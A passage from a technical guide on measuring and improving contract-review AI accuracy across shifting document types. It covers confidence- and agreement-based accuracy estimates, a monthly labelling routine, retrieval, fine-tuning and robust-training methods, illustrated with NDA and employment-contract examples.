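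A loss rate of 87% against a win rate of 2% is surprisingly lopsided for models trained in the same way on the same number of prompts, so the result needs replication. The use of random samples is worth copying whether or not the result replicates. A firm can split its old NDAs at random several times, measure the distance between the halves each time, and treat a new distance as a change only if it falls outside the range of those measurements.

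### Why the text can't settle accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that labelled old documents and unlabelled new ones are not enough to determine accuracy on the new ones. In the notation used earlier, the firm knows p(x, y) for the source and p(x) for the target. It can calculate target accuracy for any system only if a further assumption determines p(y | x) for the target, the correct answer to each new question. Therefore, no single method can work for every kind of shift.

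Here is an invented example. A crude system decides whether a confidentiality duty survives termination by checking which of two templates the contract uses. It answers "yes" for the long template and "no" for the short one. In the old contracts, each template accounts for half the documents. The duty survives in 90% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones, so the system is right 80% of the time. This month, 70% of the contracts use the long template. There are at least two possible explanations:

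- Staff are choosing the long template more often, but the duty survives in the same share of each template as before. Accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%.
- More clients want the duty to survive, and staff choose templates for each kind of client as they did before. The base rate of surviving duties must then have risen from 60% to 92%, and accuracy is 76%.

The firm can't tell from the unlabelled contracts whether accuracy has risen or fallen by four points, because the contracts look the same in both cases.

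### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), assumes that a confidence cutoff that works on the old documents will also work on the new ones. It has three steps:

1. Run the system on labelled source documents and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a cutoff so that the share of answers above it equals the system's accuracy on those documents.
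3. Run the system on the unlabelled target documents. The share of answers above the same cutoff is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the system answered ten questions about NDAs and got eight right. These are its confidence scores, in percent:

| Documents | Above the cutoff of 75 | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| NDAs | 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 86, 81, 77 | 70, 55 |
| Employment contracts | 98, 94, 91, 84, 79, 76 | 72, 66, 61, 48 |

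Six of the ten employment answers are above the cutoff, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. It doesn't matter which two NDA answers were wrong, because the cutoff is chosen only so that two NDA answers fall below it. Two simpler methods give higher estimates. The first uses the average confidence on the employment contracts, which is 77%. The second subtracts the seven-point drop in average confidence from the NDA accuracy, which gives 73%. With real data, the firm would need hundreds of answers rather than ten.

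Garg and colleagues tested ATC mainly on images, but also on two collections of text with a small fine-tuned model. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points on product reviews and about 7 on online comments. On four image datasets, the average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points when the pictures showed new varieties of familiar objects, compared with 4 to 10 points when the varieties were familiar and only the pictures had changed. By analogy, ATC is probably safer for monitoring a model as NDAs change than for judging how well it will handle employment contracts.

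The researchers also proved that ATC works in a simple model where a system uses both a cue that is always reliable and a shortcut whose reliability changes. Their proof doesn't cover a system like Finder B, which looks only at headings, or a change in the reliable cue itself. The estimate can be too high if that cue covers a narrower range in the new documents.

ATC can fail completely when a contract gives a familiar word a new meaning. The model's stated confidence may then be no guide to its errors, as Wu and Xiao found with one model, and an estimate based on that confidence would count many wrong answers as right.

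ATC also needs a usable score, which a language model doesn't always provide. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares four sources of one:

- the model's own statement of how likely it is to be right
- the share of repeated attempts that agree
- the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer
- the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct

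The last two require access to the model's internal probabilities. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) relied on stated confidence because most closed models, such as GPT-5, don't reveal these probabilities.

Stated confidence may take too few values for setting a cutoff. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that a score can rank answers well and still be unusable for this reason. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence for 70 out of 100 answers and 90% for the other 30. A cutoff can put 70% or 100% of the answers above it, but not 80%. Scores based on agreement across repeated attempts have a similar problem, since models often give the same answer every time. The different scores also aren't interchangeable. Results in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence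 Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) suggest that the relationship between word probabilities and agreement across attempts changes from one dataset to another.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Measuring how often two models give the same answer does not require knowing the right answer. The simplest estimate treats the rate of disagreement as the error rate, which fails if the models make the same mistakes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a better method, based on the linear relationship, mentioned earlier, between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. It found that when this relationship holds, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. A firm can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels in the target document type, and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on that type from its accuracy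 on familiar documents.

Suppose three models answer questions about NDAs and employment contracts:

| Pair | Agreement on NDAs | Agreement on employment contracts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92% | 83% |
| A and C | 88% | 78% |
| B and C | 85% | 74% |

The researchers rescale each percentage with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, because this makes the points fit a straight line better. In this example the line is about

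Φ⁻¹(agreement on employment contracts) = 0.9 × Φ⁻¹(agreement on NDAs) − 0.3

If model A answers 90% of the NDA questions correctly, its transformed accuracy is Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. The line maps this to 0.85, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80% on employment contracts.

Users can judge whether the method's estimate is reliable by checking whether agreement between models follows a line. On images of cancer tissue from different laboratories, Baek and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor agreement did, so a user would have known not to trust the estimate. Where agreement did follow a line, estimates were off by an average of two points or less. The check needs many more than three pairs of models to be meaningful, and most of this evidence comes from images.

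*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on language models that had been fine-tuned to answer questions about encyclopaedia articles and were then asked about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Estimates from agreement were off by 3% to 5% of the true score, and those from ATC by 19% to 24%, although ATC is awkward to apply when the answer is a passage of text. Copies of one model agreed too often on the new data if their fine-tuning differed only in the order or choice of examples. The method worked when each copy started with a different random final layer, or when the copies came from different base models. It did not give reliable predictions for models used without fine-tuning, which rules out many contract systems that rely on prompts.

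Both versions assume that models will disagree more as they make more mistakes. If a court ruling makes a common non-compete clause void, every model may keep labelling the clause valid, so accuracy would fall without any increase in disagreement. Shared errors are common even without a new ruling. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Accurate models tended to share more errors than inaccurate ones.

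A firm can check its own models for shared errors on labelled NDAs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers from two models in which at least one answer is wrong, and measures the share in which both are wrong in the same way. For four pairs of models on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. Agreement between two models is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct when their share is near 2% than when it is near 47%.

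Adding a more general model has improved performance estimates only slightly. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the predictions of a specialised image classifier with those of a general model, then estimated the classifier's performance from how well it agreed with the combined predictions. Their estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. If errors on contracts were similar, a firm couldn't rely on such an estimate to detect a five-point fall in performance.

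### When the cause of the change is missing from the data

A firm could also reweight its old test results to resemble the new contracts. Suppose 10% of the old contracts and 30% of the new ones mention a staff handbook. Each old contract that mentions one then counts as three contracts, and each of the others counts as 0.78. The reweighted error rate is a fair estimate for the new contracts if mention of a handbook is the only relevant difference.

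Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, ask how wrong such an estimate could be if something relevant is missing. The missing information may be outside the text, such as which side the client is on. It may also be in the contract but absent from the embedding that the calculation uses. They derive a limit on the damage:

worst-case error = reweighted estimate + (ρ × C_Y × C_D) × σ × ν

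The firm can measure σ, the typical error in predicting which answers the system will get wrong, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The average squared weight is ν², here 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × 0.78² = 1.44, so ν is 1.2. The terms in brackets describe the missing information. C_Y is how much that information would help to predict the system's errors, C_D is how much it would help to explain the difference between old and new contracts, and ρ is how closely the two effects are related.

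Suppose the reweighted estimate is an error rate of 12% and σ is 0.3. If the product in brackets is 0.1, the worst case is 12% + 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.2, or 15.6%. If the product is 0.5, the worst case is 30%. The firm can't measure the product directly, but it can hide something it knows, such as the governing law, and calculate the product for that. It then has to judge whether the unknown information could matter more than the governing law.

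Lin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1's answers to a familiar set of mathematics problems and two altered versions, one with superficial changes such as new numbers and a harder one that needed different reasoning. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both altered versions, and more so for the harder one. Four older, simpler models barely distinguished the familiar problems from the harder ones, which is further evidence that text distance can miss an important change.

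The researchers could make the bound match the true result, but they used the correct answers to find the right setting, and a firm wouldn't have those answers. Settings also don't carry over well from one dataset to another. When Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models, the best value of the product was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, and too high a value made the models worse.

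The bound also assumes that any contract that could appear in the new set could have appeared in the old one. A move from NDAs to employment contracts violates this assumption, because no weighting of NDAs will produce a clause on sick pay. The method is better suited to gradual change within one document type.

### A monthly routine for a legal team

All of these estimates depend on assumptions that the firm can't fully check without labels, so it should label a small random sample every month and use the estimates to decide which other documents to review. The numbers below are a starting point, not an industry standard.

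*What to log.* For each contract, the team records the document type, template, governing law, client, the client's side and any schedules or policies the system received. For each answer, it records the exact instructions, the versions of the playbook and the model, the answer, the quoted passage, any confidence score and any correction by a lawyer. These corrections are useful but incomplete, because lawyers will notice a false alarm but may never learn of a clause that the system missed.

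*How many items to label.* Each month, the team draws contracts at random and picks one question at random for each. A lawyer answers it from the full contract without seeing the system's answer. Using one question per contract keeps the answers independent. If the system was 90% accurate when the firm approved it, the team could use these alarm levels:

| Answers labelled each month | Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of detecting a fall to 80% in the first month | Chance within two months |
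|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 errors | 3% | 39% | 63% |
| 60 | 11 errors | 3% | 68% | 90% |
| 120 | 19 errors | 3% | 90% | 99% |

Sixty answers a month is a reasonable compromise for a team with enough contracts. Even if the system never changed, the team would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should respond to an alarm by labelling another 60 answers from the same month. If employment contracts are only 5% of the work, a random sample of 60 answers will include about three from them. The team should label an extra 30 answers from employment contracts each month while that document type is new, and report them separately. It should also keep results from contracts it chose for looking unusual out of the average, since they would make accuracy look too low.

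If a model (the grader) helps with the labelling, the team has to correct for its errors in a way that allows the system's accuracy to change. Suppose 95% of the answers that the grader accepted in January were right. Applying the same 95% in June would hide some of any fall in accuracy, because a less accurate system gives the grader more wrong answers to accept by mistake. Lee and colleagues show that most earlier corrections make assumptions of this kind. Their formula for correcting a grader's score avoids this problem as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

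*What triggers a new test.* Some events call for a new labelled test however normal the numbers look:

- a new document type, or a client on the other side of the deal
- a new playbook, or a ruling or statute that changes the effect of a clause
- a missed clause that could have caused serious loss

The team should also run a new test if the second monthly sample confirms an alarm. A change in the text is weaker evidence, so if the classifier's result or MAUVE falls outside its usual range, a lawyer should read the ten contracts that look least like earlier ones and label some of the answers. The lawyer should do the same if estimated accuracy falls by more than the method's error on past months with labels.

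The team should keep using the same model version where the supplier allows it, and keep a set of labelled contracts of each document type for comparing versions. Before switching, it should run the old version twice on these contracts to see how many answers change between runs, then run the new one. It should count right answers that became wrong separately from wrong answers that became right. The prompt and the grader should stay the same throughout. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the team can send it the same few questions every week and investigate when more answers change than usual.

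A new model version also makes the old confidence cutoffs and agreement lines invalid, so the team has to recalculate them on labelled contracts. Distances can change too if they come from the model's own embeddings, as in LENS, where average MAUVE for the shifts over time was 0.51 with Llama 3 8B and 0.55 with Qwen 2.5 14B. The team can avoid this by using one separate embedding model throughout, and by recalculating the baseline from stored contracts if it replaces that model.

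## Improving performance across document types

If a test shows that the NDA system does badly on employment contracts, the firm can change what the model receives or change the model itself. Rewriting a prompt takes a lawyer a few hours, while training usually needs labelled contracts, so a firm would normally try the options in roughly this order:

| Change | Main cost | Differences it can address |
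|---|---|---|
| Definitions and a playbook for the new type | A few hours of an employment lawyer's time | Client's side, playbook rules, legal effect of words |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Choosing and checking the examples | Wording, rules for what counts as an answer |
| Retrieval of related clauses and documents | Engineering, and access to the documents | Length, position, text outside the clause |
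| Separate checks | Several model calls for each question | Questions that depend on several passages |
| Fine-tuning on the target type | Labelled contracts of that type | Wording, base rates, labelling rules |
| Fine-tuning on a mixture of types | Labelled contracts of every type | The same, for several types at once |
| Further training on legal text | A large collection of text, and computing time | Vocabulary and style |

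Each option leaves some problems unsolved, as one question shows. Suppose the client is an employer whose playbook requires employees' confidentiality duties to last at least two years after the job ends. The firm asks whether a contract complies. The contract contains the imaginary clause 11 from earlier, headed "Conduct", which bans disclosure during and after the employment and makes the Information Policy in the staff handbook part of the contract. That policy includes this sentence:

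> Your duty of confidentiality ends twelve months after you leave, except for trade secrets.

The contract violates the playbook because its confidentiality duty ends a year too early for everything except trade secrets. But the old prompt instructs the model to find the Recipient's confidentiality duty and flag it if it lasts more than three years. The model finds no Recipient, so it reports that the contract has no such duty.

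### Definitions and a playbook for the new type

An employment lawyer rewrites the instructions to explain that the client is the employer, that the duty binds the Employee and may appear under any heading, and that a duty ending within two years of the employee's departure violates the playbook. The system now finds clause 11 but reports that the duty complies because it has no time limit. The system now has the right party and playbook rule, but it still hasn't received the handbook.

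Wu and Xiao's experiments support giving a model the original definitions of terms, or explanations based on them. On questions about invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 69.9% of the time without a definition, 96.6% with the original one, and 94.9% with a short explanation that a model had written from the original. When DeepSeek explained the term from general knowledge, its accuracy was only 70.8%, because the explanation corrected 86 answers and spoiled 79. A firm is therefore unlikely to gain much by asking a model to write a guide to a client's employment terms from general knowledge.

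Quoting a definition may also be safer than paraphrasing it. On questions about the glossaries of Reddit communities, the original entries corrected 243 answers and introduced 9 errors, while model-written explanations corrected 171 and introduced 58. This comparison may favour the original entries, because the question writers had seen them. Gains on real contracts are smaller. As described earlier, definitions corrected only about half of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on questions about CUAD contracts, and they introduced new ones.

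The instructions should also specify the form of the answer. Liu and colleagues gave each model the whole contract, a specific question for each kind of clause and a set phrase to return if there was no relevant clause. On ContractNLI, Baratov and colleagues tested a fixed form in which the model writes a short explanation and then a label. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen-3.5 27B failed to give a usable label for 68.6% of questions without the form and 0.3% with it. But the same combination made nearly all of Gemma-4 26B's answers unusable. A firm that adds employment instructions should therefore check for unusable answers before concluding that the model has misunderstood the contracts.

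### Worked examples in the prompt

The lawyer next adds three employment contracts to the prompt, each with its correct answer. One puts the duty under "Conduct", another puts it in a separate letter, and the third has no such duty. Examples can show what is hard to state as a rule, such as the many ways of wording a duty or how much of a clause to quote. These would help the system find clause 11 more reliably, but it would still need the handbook. If the examples always had the time limit in the contract itself, they might make the model less likely to look elsewhere.

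The evidence from contracts is old and mixed. *Evaluating Customized vs. Generalist Transformer-based Models for Legal Contract Classification* (Singh, Karaca and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two tasks. Giving the model a few examples raised its F1, averaged over all categories, from 22.2 to 32.5 on finding unfair terms in online terms of service, but lowered it from 56.7 to 51.1 on sorting contract provisions into 100 topics. Perhaps a few examples can illustrate most of the eight kinds of unfair term but only a small part of the 100 topics.

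There seems to be no controlled test of whether examples from the target contract type help a current model when it is applied to a different type of contract. A firm can run one by testing the model on the same employment contracts with no examples, with NDA examples, and with employment contract examples. The examples must come from contracts outside the test set.

### Retrieval of related clauses and documents

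The firm now gives the system the handbook as well. If the handbook is the current version, the system finds the twelve-month limit and correctly reports a violation.

If the contract and the handbook are short, the firm can submit both in full. Otherwise it needs *retrieval*, a search that selects relevant passages and sends only those to the model. Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *RagHarnessDebugger*, compared retrieval with reading the whole contract on ContractNLI. They used GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning off or at its minimum, and limited the selected passages to about 3,200 characters. The main test had 400 questions about 100 NDAs, and a second had 374 questions about 22 other NDAs. These are the combined accuracies of the two models:

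| Text the models read | 100 NDAs | 22 other NDAs |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from a keyword search | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| Passages from the search after Jev reranks them | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| The whole contract | 80.3% | 78.3% |

Better ranking raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points, and the models then did about as well with a few passages as with the whole contract. This is encouraging for retrieval, but NDAs are short, and searching an eighty-page services agreement means ruling out much more text.

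A search can also miss text that uses different words from the question. If the policy said only "these rules stop applying twelve months after you leave", a search for confidentiality might not find it. Clause 11 names the policy, though, so software could follow that reference instead of relying on similar wording.

*CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of legal retrieval, relies on software's ability to detect cross-references automatically. In one example, a provision reimburses police costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Someone searching for a description of those cases could easily miss the provision, because the description is in paragraph 4(1).

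Commercial contracts present the same difficulty. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) describes clauses with exceptions "as set forth in Sections 9 and 11(a)", sections that may be pages away. Its annotators kept the entire section or subsection around each relevant clause, which is a sensible rule for a review system too. The dataset is for finding earlier clauses to reuse in drafting and contains more than 126,000 query-clause pairs. Annotators disagreed substantially on 21% of the ratings, so the best passage to retrieve is partly a matter of judgment. Models tested on the dataset search clauses that people have already extracted, while a review system has to start with whole contracts.

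A search for relevant passages can also miss the definitions of the terms they use. In Wu and Xiao's CUAD searches, fewer than half of the selected sets of passages contained the relevant definition. A firm can reduce this problem by automatically adding the definition of every capitalised term in the selected passages.

A system can retrieve the right text and still misjudge it. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system for handling proposed contract changes. The system had trouble with larger budgets and new milestone dates. In the employment example, twelve-month and twenty-four-month limits look almost the same, but only the first violates the playbook. Suppliers might also accept different terms, but the industrial system had no information about which supplier was involved, and better clause retrieval wouldn't have provided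 it.

### Separate checks

The firm can split the question the model gets wrong into smaller ones and ask each separately: who owes the duty, when it ends, which exceptions apply and whether the result satisfies the playbook. This may help when terms that an NDA puts in one clause are spread over several passages in an employment contract. A lawyer can also see which step went wrong.

Correct answers to separate questions can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose one question is whether clause 11 gives an end date, and another is whether the Information Policy imposes a confidentiality duty. The correct answer to both is no, because clause 11 gives no end date and the policy only limits a duty that clause 11 imposes. A program that combined the two answers might conclude that the duty never ends. The model needs both passages in its input when it makes the final decision.

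Dechtiar and colleagues found a similar fault in their own system. After a first answer, the system checked whether the quoted passages were genuine, addressed the statement and supported the answer, and whether any defined terms were missing. It could then fetch more text or choose another answer. One check divided each statement into five elements and reopened the answer if any one looked wrong. This was a mistake because an NDA can mention employees and confidential information without specifying whether the recipient may share that information with employees.

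In the main test, the first version of the system corrected 20.9% of the wrong answers (33) and made 5.3% of the right ones wrong (34). Accuracy barely changed because there were about four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The researchers then fixed the faulty check and tightened the conditions for changing an answer. The revised system corrected 15 answers and introduced 6 errors, raising accuracy by 1.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.3). On the other 22 NDAs, accuracy rose by 0.9 points (0.0 to 2.0).

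Evidence from a law exam is less favourable. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested a Japanese legal model on bar exam questions that contain several statements. When the model judged each statement separately, it scored 116 and 120 out of 175 on two exam papers. With a similar amount of computation, it scored 130 and 129 when it answered whole questions and took a vote over four attempts. Shin's explanation is that separating the statements hides useful relationships between them. In another test, the model reread the statutes it had cited and reconsidered its answers, which corrected 38 answers but made 44 correct ones wrong.

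Zhang and colleagues also found almost no net gain from asking GPT-5.6 Luna about ContractNLI statements one at a time. There is therefore little evidence that splitting a review improves accuracy in general. A firm should split a question when it has found a specific step that fails, and then test whether splitting fixes that step.

### Fine-tuning on the target type

If the firm labels enough employment contracts, it can fine-tune a model on them. The model can learn that a confidentiality duty may appear under "Conduct", how often each clause occurs and how the annotators decide borderline cases, but not the contents of a missing handbook. If the training examples include only the signed contracts, two copies of clause 11 may have opposite labels, with nothing in the text to explain the difference. If every training contract has a confidentiality duty, the model may also learn to report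 one everywhere.

An October 2026 study by Baratov and colleagues shows that fine-tuning can still be valuable. Their reproduction of Koreeda and Manning's 2021 model, a version of BERT fine-tuned on ContractNLI's labelled NDAs, scored 86.9% on the test contracts. The best of ten prompted open models, Gemma-4 26B, scored 81.2% in the main comparison. Using the fixed answer form instead of reasoning mode raised its accuracy to 82.7%, still about four points below the fine-tuned BERT model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of mostly larger or closed models, the best score was 83.2%.

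Much of the remaining gap may come from ContractNLI's rules for "not mentioned". About 250 of Gemma's roughly 390 errors in the main comparison were on statements with that label. The prompt gave no worked examples and explained the label only as "unrelated". A fine-tuned model could learn the annotators' rules from the labels, and a more detailed prompt might convey some of them. Fine-tuning's 5.7-point advantage over this simple prompt may therefore be larger than its advantage over a good one.

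The fine-tuned model was also worse than Gemma at finding contradictions, with an F1 of 0.34 averaged over the 17 statements, compared with 0.44 for Gemma. A firm that mainly wants to find terms that conflict with its requirements might prefer Gemma despite its lower accuracy.

All the training and test contracts in this comparison were NDAs. The result supports fine-tuning for document types for which the firm has many labelled examples, but it doesn't show how well a model fine-tuned on NDAs would perform on employment contracts. Older comparisons on shifted data, such as BOSS, used models that are now several generations old.

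### Fine-tuning on a mixture of types

The firm can train a single model on NDAs, services agreements and employment contracts together instead of building one model per type. It then has only one model to maintain, and what the model learns from one type may help with another. In an experiment on Chinese contracts, Wang, Song and colleagues found a small benefit of this kind, but only for types that the models had seen in training.

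Mixing document types in the training data can also produce contradictory labels, because the same clause can violate the playbook for one type and satisfy it for another. Each training example should therefore include the document type, the client's side and the applicable playbook rule. Without this information, the model has to guess which rule applies or default to the more common answer.

The largest document type can also dominate training. If the training set has 9,000 NDA examples and 500 employment examples, the model can do well on average while doing poorly on employment contracts. The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of examples from each type during training. However, the model will then see each employment example much more often than each NDA example, so it may memorise the employment examples, and the repetition doesn't add new ways of wording a clause.

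### Further training on legal text

A firm can also train a model on unlabelled legal documents before fine-tuning it, to familiarise it with legal vocabulary. This addresses changes in wording, but unlabelled text doesn't show which terms the firm's client accepts. This training also takes a lot of computing. Even with the small models that Shaghaghian and colleagues used in 2020, one pass through the training text took seven to eight hours.

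Singh and colleagues compared 13 legal-specific models with 9 general ones on three contract tasks. The first was to identify unfair terms in online terms of service. The second was to sort provisions from US company filings into 100 topics. The third was to decide which obligations, rights and prohibitions a lease clause creates for a given party. These are the F1 scores of four models, averaged over the categories in each task:

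| Task | BERT (general) | Contracts-BERT | Legal-BERT | RoBERTa-large (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair terms | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Topics of provisions | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| Duties and rights in leases | 75.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 |

The two legal models are the same size as BERT and beat it by 0.4 to 2.4 points. RoBERTa-large has about three times as many parameters. The better legal model beat it by 1.8 points on unfair terms, trailed it by 1.1 on topics and practically matched it on leases. The paper concludes that legal-specific models "consistently outperform" general ones, but these scores support only a modest advantage over general models of similar size.

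The legal models' advantage over the general models is uncertain. For the first two tasks, the researchers trained each legal model five times and reported the best run's test score, and for leases they averaged the best three. They took most of the general models' scores from earlier papers. In the topics task, however, they gave the legal models shorter extracts to save time, which they estimate lowered those models' scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

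More legal text didn't necessarily help. Contracts-BERT was trained on 76,000 US contracts. PoL-BERT, a larger model trained on 10 million legal documents of many kinds, scored 77.9 on unfair terms and 79.1 on topics. Its score of 15.8 on leases is so low that the training may have failed. Singh and colleagues suggest that court decisions and legislation diluted what the newer models learned about contracts. PoL-BERT differs from Contracts-BERT in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

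SaulLM and Mistral are a closer match because SaulLM is a Mistral model trained further on legal text. SaulLM scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on the three tasks. The researchers fine-tuned and tested each model on the same kind of document, so the results can't show whether legal pretraining reduces the drop in performance when a model moves to a new type of contract.

### A contract adapter and its side effects

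Training a model for one task can make it worse at another. One way to limit the damage is to use an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. A firm can switch the adapter on for contracts and off for everything else.

Shin built such an adapter for XLaw-JP-27B, an open model for Japanese law based on Qwen3.8-27B. The review test had 93 clauses from government model contracts, including NDAs, licences and joint research agreements. The score is the share of points the model raised from a checklist based on official commentary. The drafting test covered six contracts and measured how fully each draft carried out a list of agreed terms.

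| Version | Contract review | Contract drafting | Bar exam, 2026 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 0.240 | 0.816 | 118 and 123 |
| Fine-tuned mainly on exam answers | 0.220 | 0.769 | 130 and 129 |
| Fine-tuned on exam answers and more contract reviews | 0.242 | 0.810 | 118 and 118 |
| Exam version with the contract adapter | 0.240 | 0.829 | 130 and 129 |

The adapter raised the drafting score from 0.769 to 0.829, but most of this gain reversed an earlier drop caused by exam training. Compared with the original model, drafting improved by only 0.013 and review didn't improve. The exam scores stayed the same because the system applies the adapter only to contract requests. When Shin instead trained the whole model on both kinds of material, the exam scores fell by 12 and 11 points. Scores on one exam paper vary a lot between runs, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain.

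Searching for relevant statutes worked better for review than the adapter did. It raised the original model's score from 0.240 to 0.270, while the adapter version reached 0.247 with the same search. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.475, but it also graded the answers and may have favoured its own. Shin works at the company that released XLaw-JP, so the disappointing review results are more persuasive than a reported success would be.

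The training data may explain some of the failure. Shin's method planted one-sided terms, such as uncapped liability for one party, in sound clauses and trained the model to find them. This did little to improve review of the official contracts, where the checklists emphasise the consequences for a start-up company. Firms that train on machine-written flaws could have the same problem with a real playbook.

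Training on short answers can also hurt performance. When Shin trained the model on 15,000 machine-written legal examples with brief answers, its score on one exam paper fell from 105 to 70. Its answers shrank from about 2,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to around 300 because it had learned to stop reasoning through the questions. A firm that fine-tunes a reasoning model only on the labels "complies" and "violates" should check for the same effect.

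Computing was a small part of the cost. Training the whole model on exams and contracts took 2.3 hours on a rented processor at $1.86 an hour, or about $4. Having experts label a single contract costs roughly a thousand times as much, by CUAD's estimate.

### Keeping performance even during training

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model to do well on the group where it currently does worst. In contract review, each document type can be a group. Let θ be the model's weights and *L(t, θ)* its average loss on type *t*. Loss is a measure of error that falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answers. The objective is

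minimise over θ: maximum of L(t, θ) over all types t

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples, so a small group has little influence. The robust method gives each type an importance weight *q(t)* and raises the weights of types with high loss:

new q(t) = q(t) × exp(η × L(t, θ)) / sum of q(s) × exp(η × L(s, θ)) over all types s

The setting η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose there are three types with equal weights, and η is 1:

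| Document type | Loss | exp(loss) | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDAs | 0.2 | 1.22 | 33% | 22% |
| Services agreements | 0.4 | 1.49 | 33% | 27% |
| Employment contracts | 1.0 | 2.72 | 33% | 50% |

The next training step reduces the weighted loss, half of which comes from employment contracts. The method then measures the losses again and repeats the process. In practice η is usually much smaller, so that one unusual batch doesn't change the weights as sharply.

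Training a model to reduce its loss on the document type where that loss is highest is the counterpart of measuring worst-type accuracy, although the type with the highest loss doesn't always have the lowest accuracy. The method needs labelled examples of every type it is meant to help. It can also focus training on a type whose labels are wrong or whose questions have no clear answer, at the expense of types where the model could still improve.

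A small group creates the opposite risk. If the model memorises 30 employment contracts, its training loss on them becomes very low and the method stops giving them extra weight, even if the model fails on new ones. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to neural networks and found that it needed strong safeguards against memorisation. The tests used images and pairs of sentences, not contracts.

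*Weight averaging* takes place after fine-tuning. It mixes the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.80 after fine-tuning on employment contracts. With α at 0.4, the mixed weight is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.62. The aim is to keep most of the model's gains on employment contracts while recovering some of the performance it lost on NDAs.

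The mixture is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. The firm can try several values of α on its development contracts and choose one that works acceptably for every type. The two models must have the same structure, and mixing usually works best when one was fine-tuned from the other. With an adapter, the firm can do the equivalent by applying only a fraction of the adapter's change.

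In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues demonstrated on image classifiers a method that averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The averaged model may perform poorly even if the original and fine-tuned models both perform well. Averaging can also bring back an outdated answer if a firm fine-tuned the model because a court ruling had changed the effect of a clause. A firm that uses a closed model can't average its weights, because the supplier doesn't release them.

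No published work appears to test either method on moving a contract-review system between document types. A firm with its own labelled contracts could compare each method with sampling equally from every type, a simpler approach and a fair baseline.

### When to accept a change

The firm should retest every document type before adopting any change. Suppose its work is 80% NDAs, 15% services agreements and 5% employment contracts. A new prompt raises accuracy on NDAs by one point, has no effect on services agreements and lowers accuracy on employment contracts by ten points. The overall average rises by 0.3 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.05 × 10), so a firm that checked only the average would adopt the prompt.

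The firm should run the old and new versions of its system on the same labelled contracts and count, for each contract type, how many answers the change corrected and how many it made wrong. It should accept the change only if the target type improves and no other type gets worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin can be small for questions where a missed clause would be expensive, but the test must be large enough to detect a loss of that size, because a small test can find "no significant difference" even when performance has dropped.

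Applying a change to only one document type reduces the risk to the others. For example, a firm can use a new prompt for employment contracts and keep the old one for NDAs. It then has to test the step that sorts documents by type, because a misclassified contract will be reviewed against the wrong playbook. Changes to shared parts, such as the search or the model version, can still affect every type.

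The failing question about clause 11 should stay in the development set as a permanent check, run both with and without the handbook. The system should report a violation when it has the handbook. Otherwise, it should report that the contract incorporates a policy it hasn't received and that it can't determine how long the duty lasts.

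## Deciding what the model may answer and what a lawyer must read

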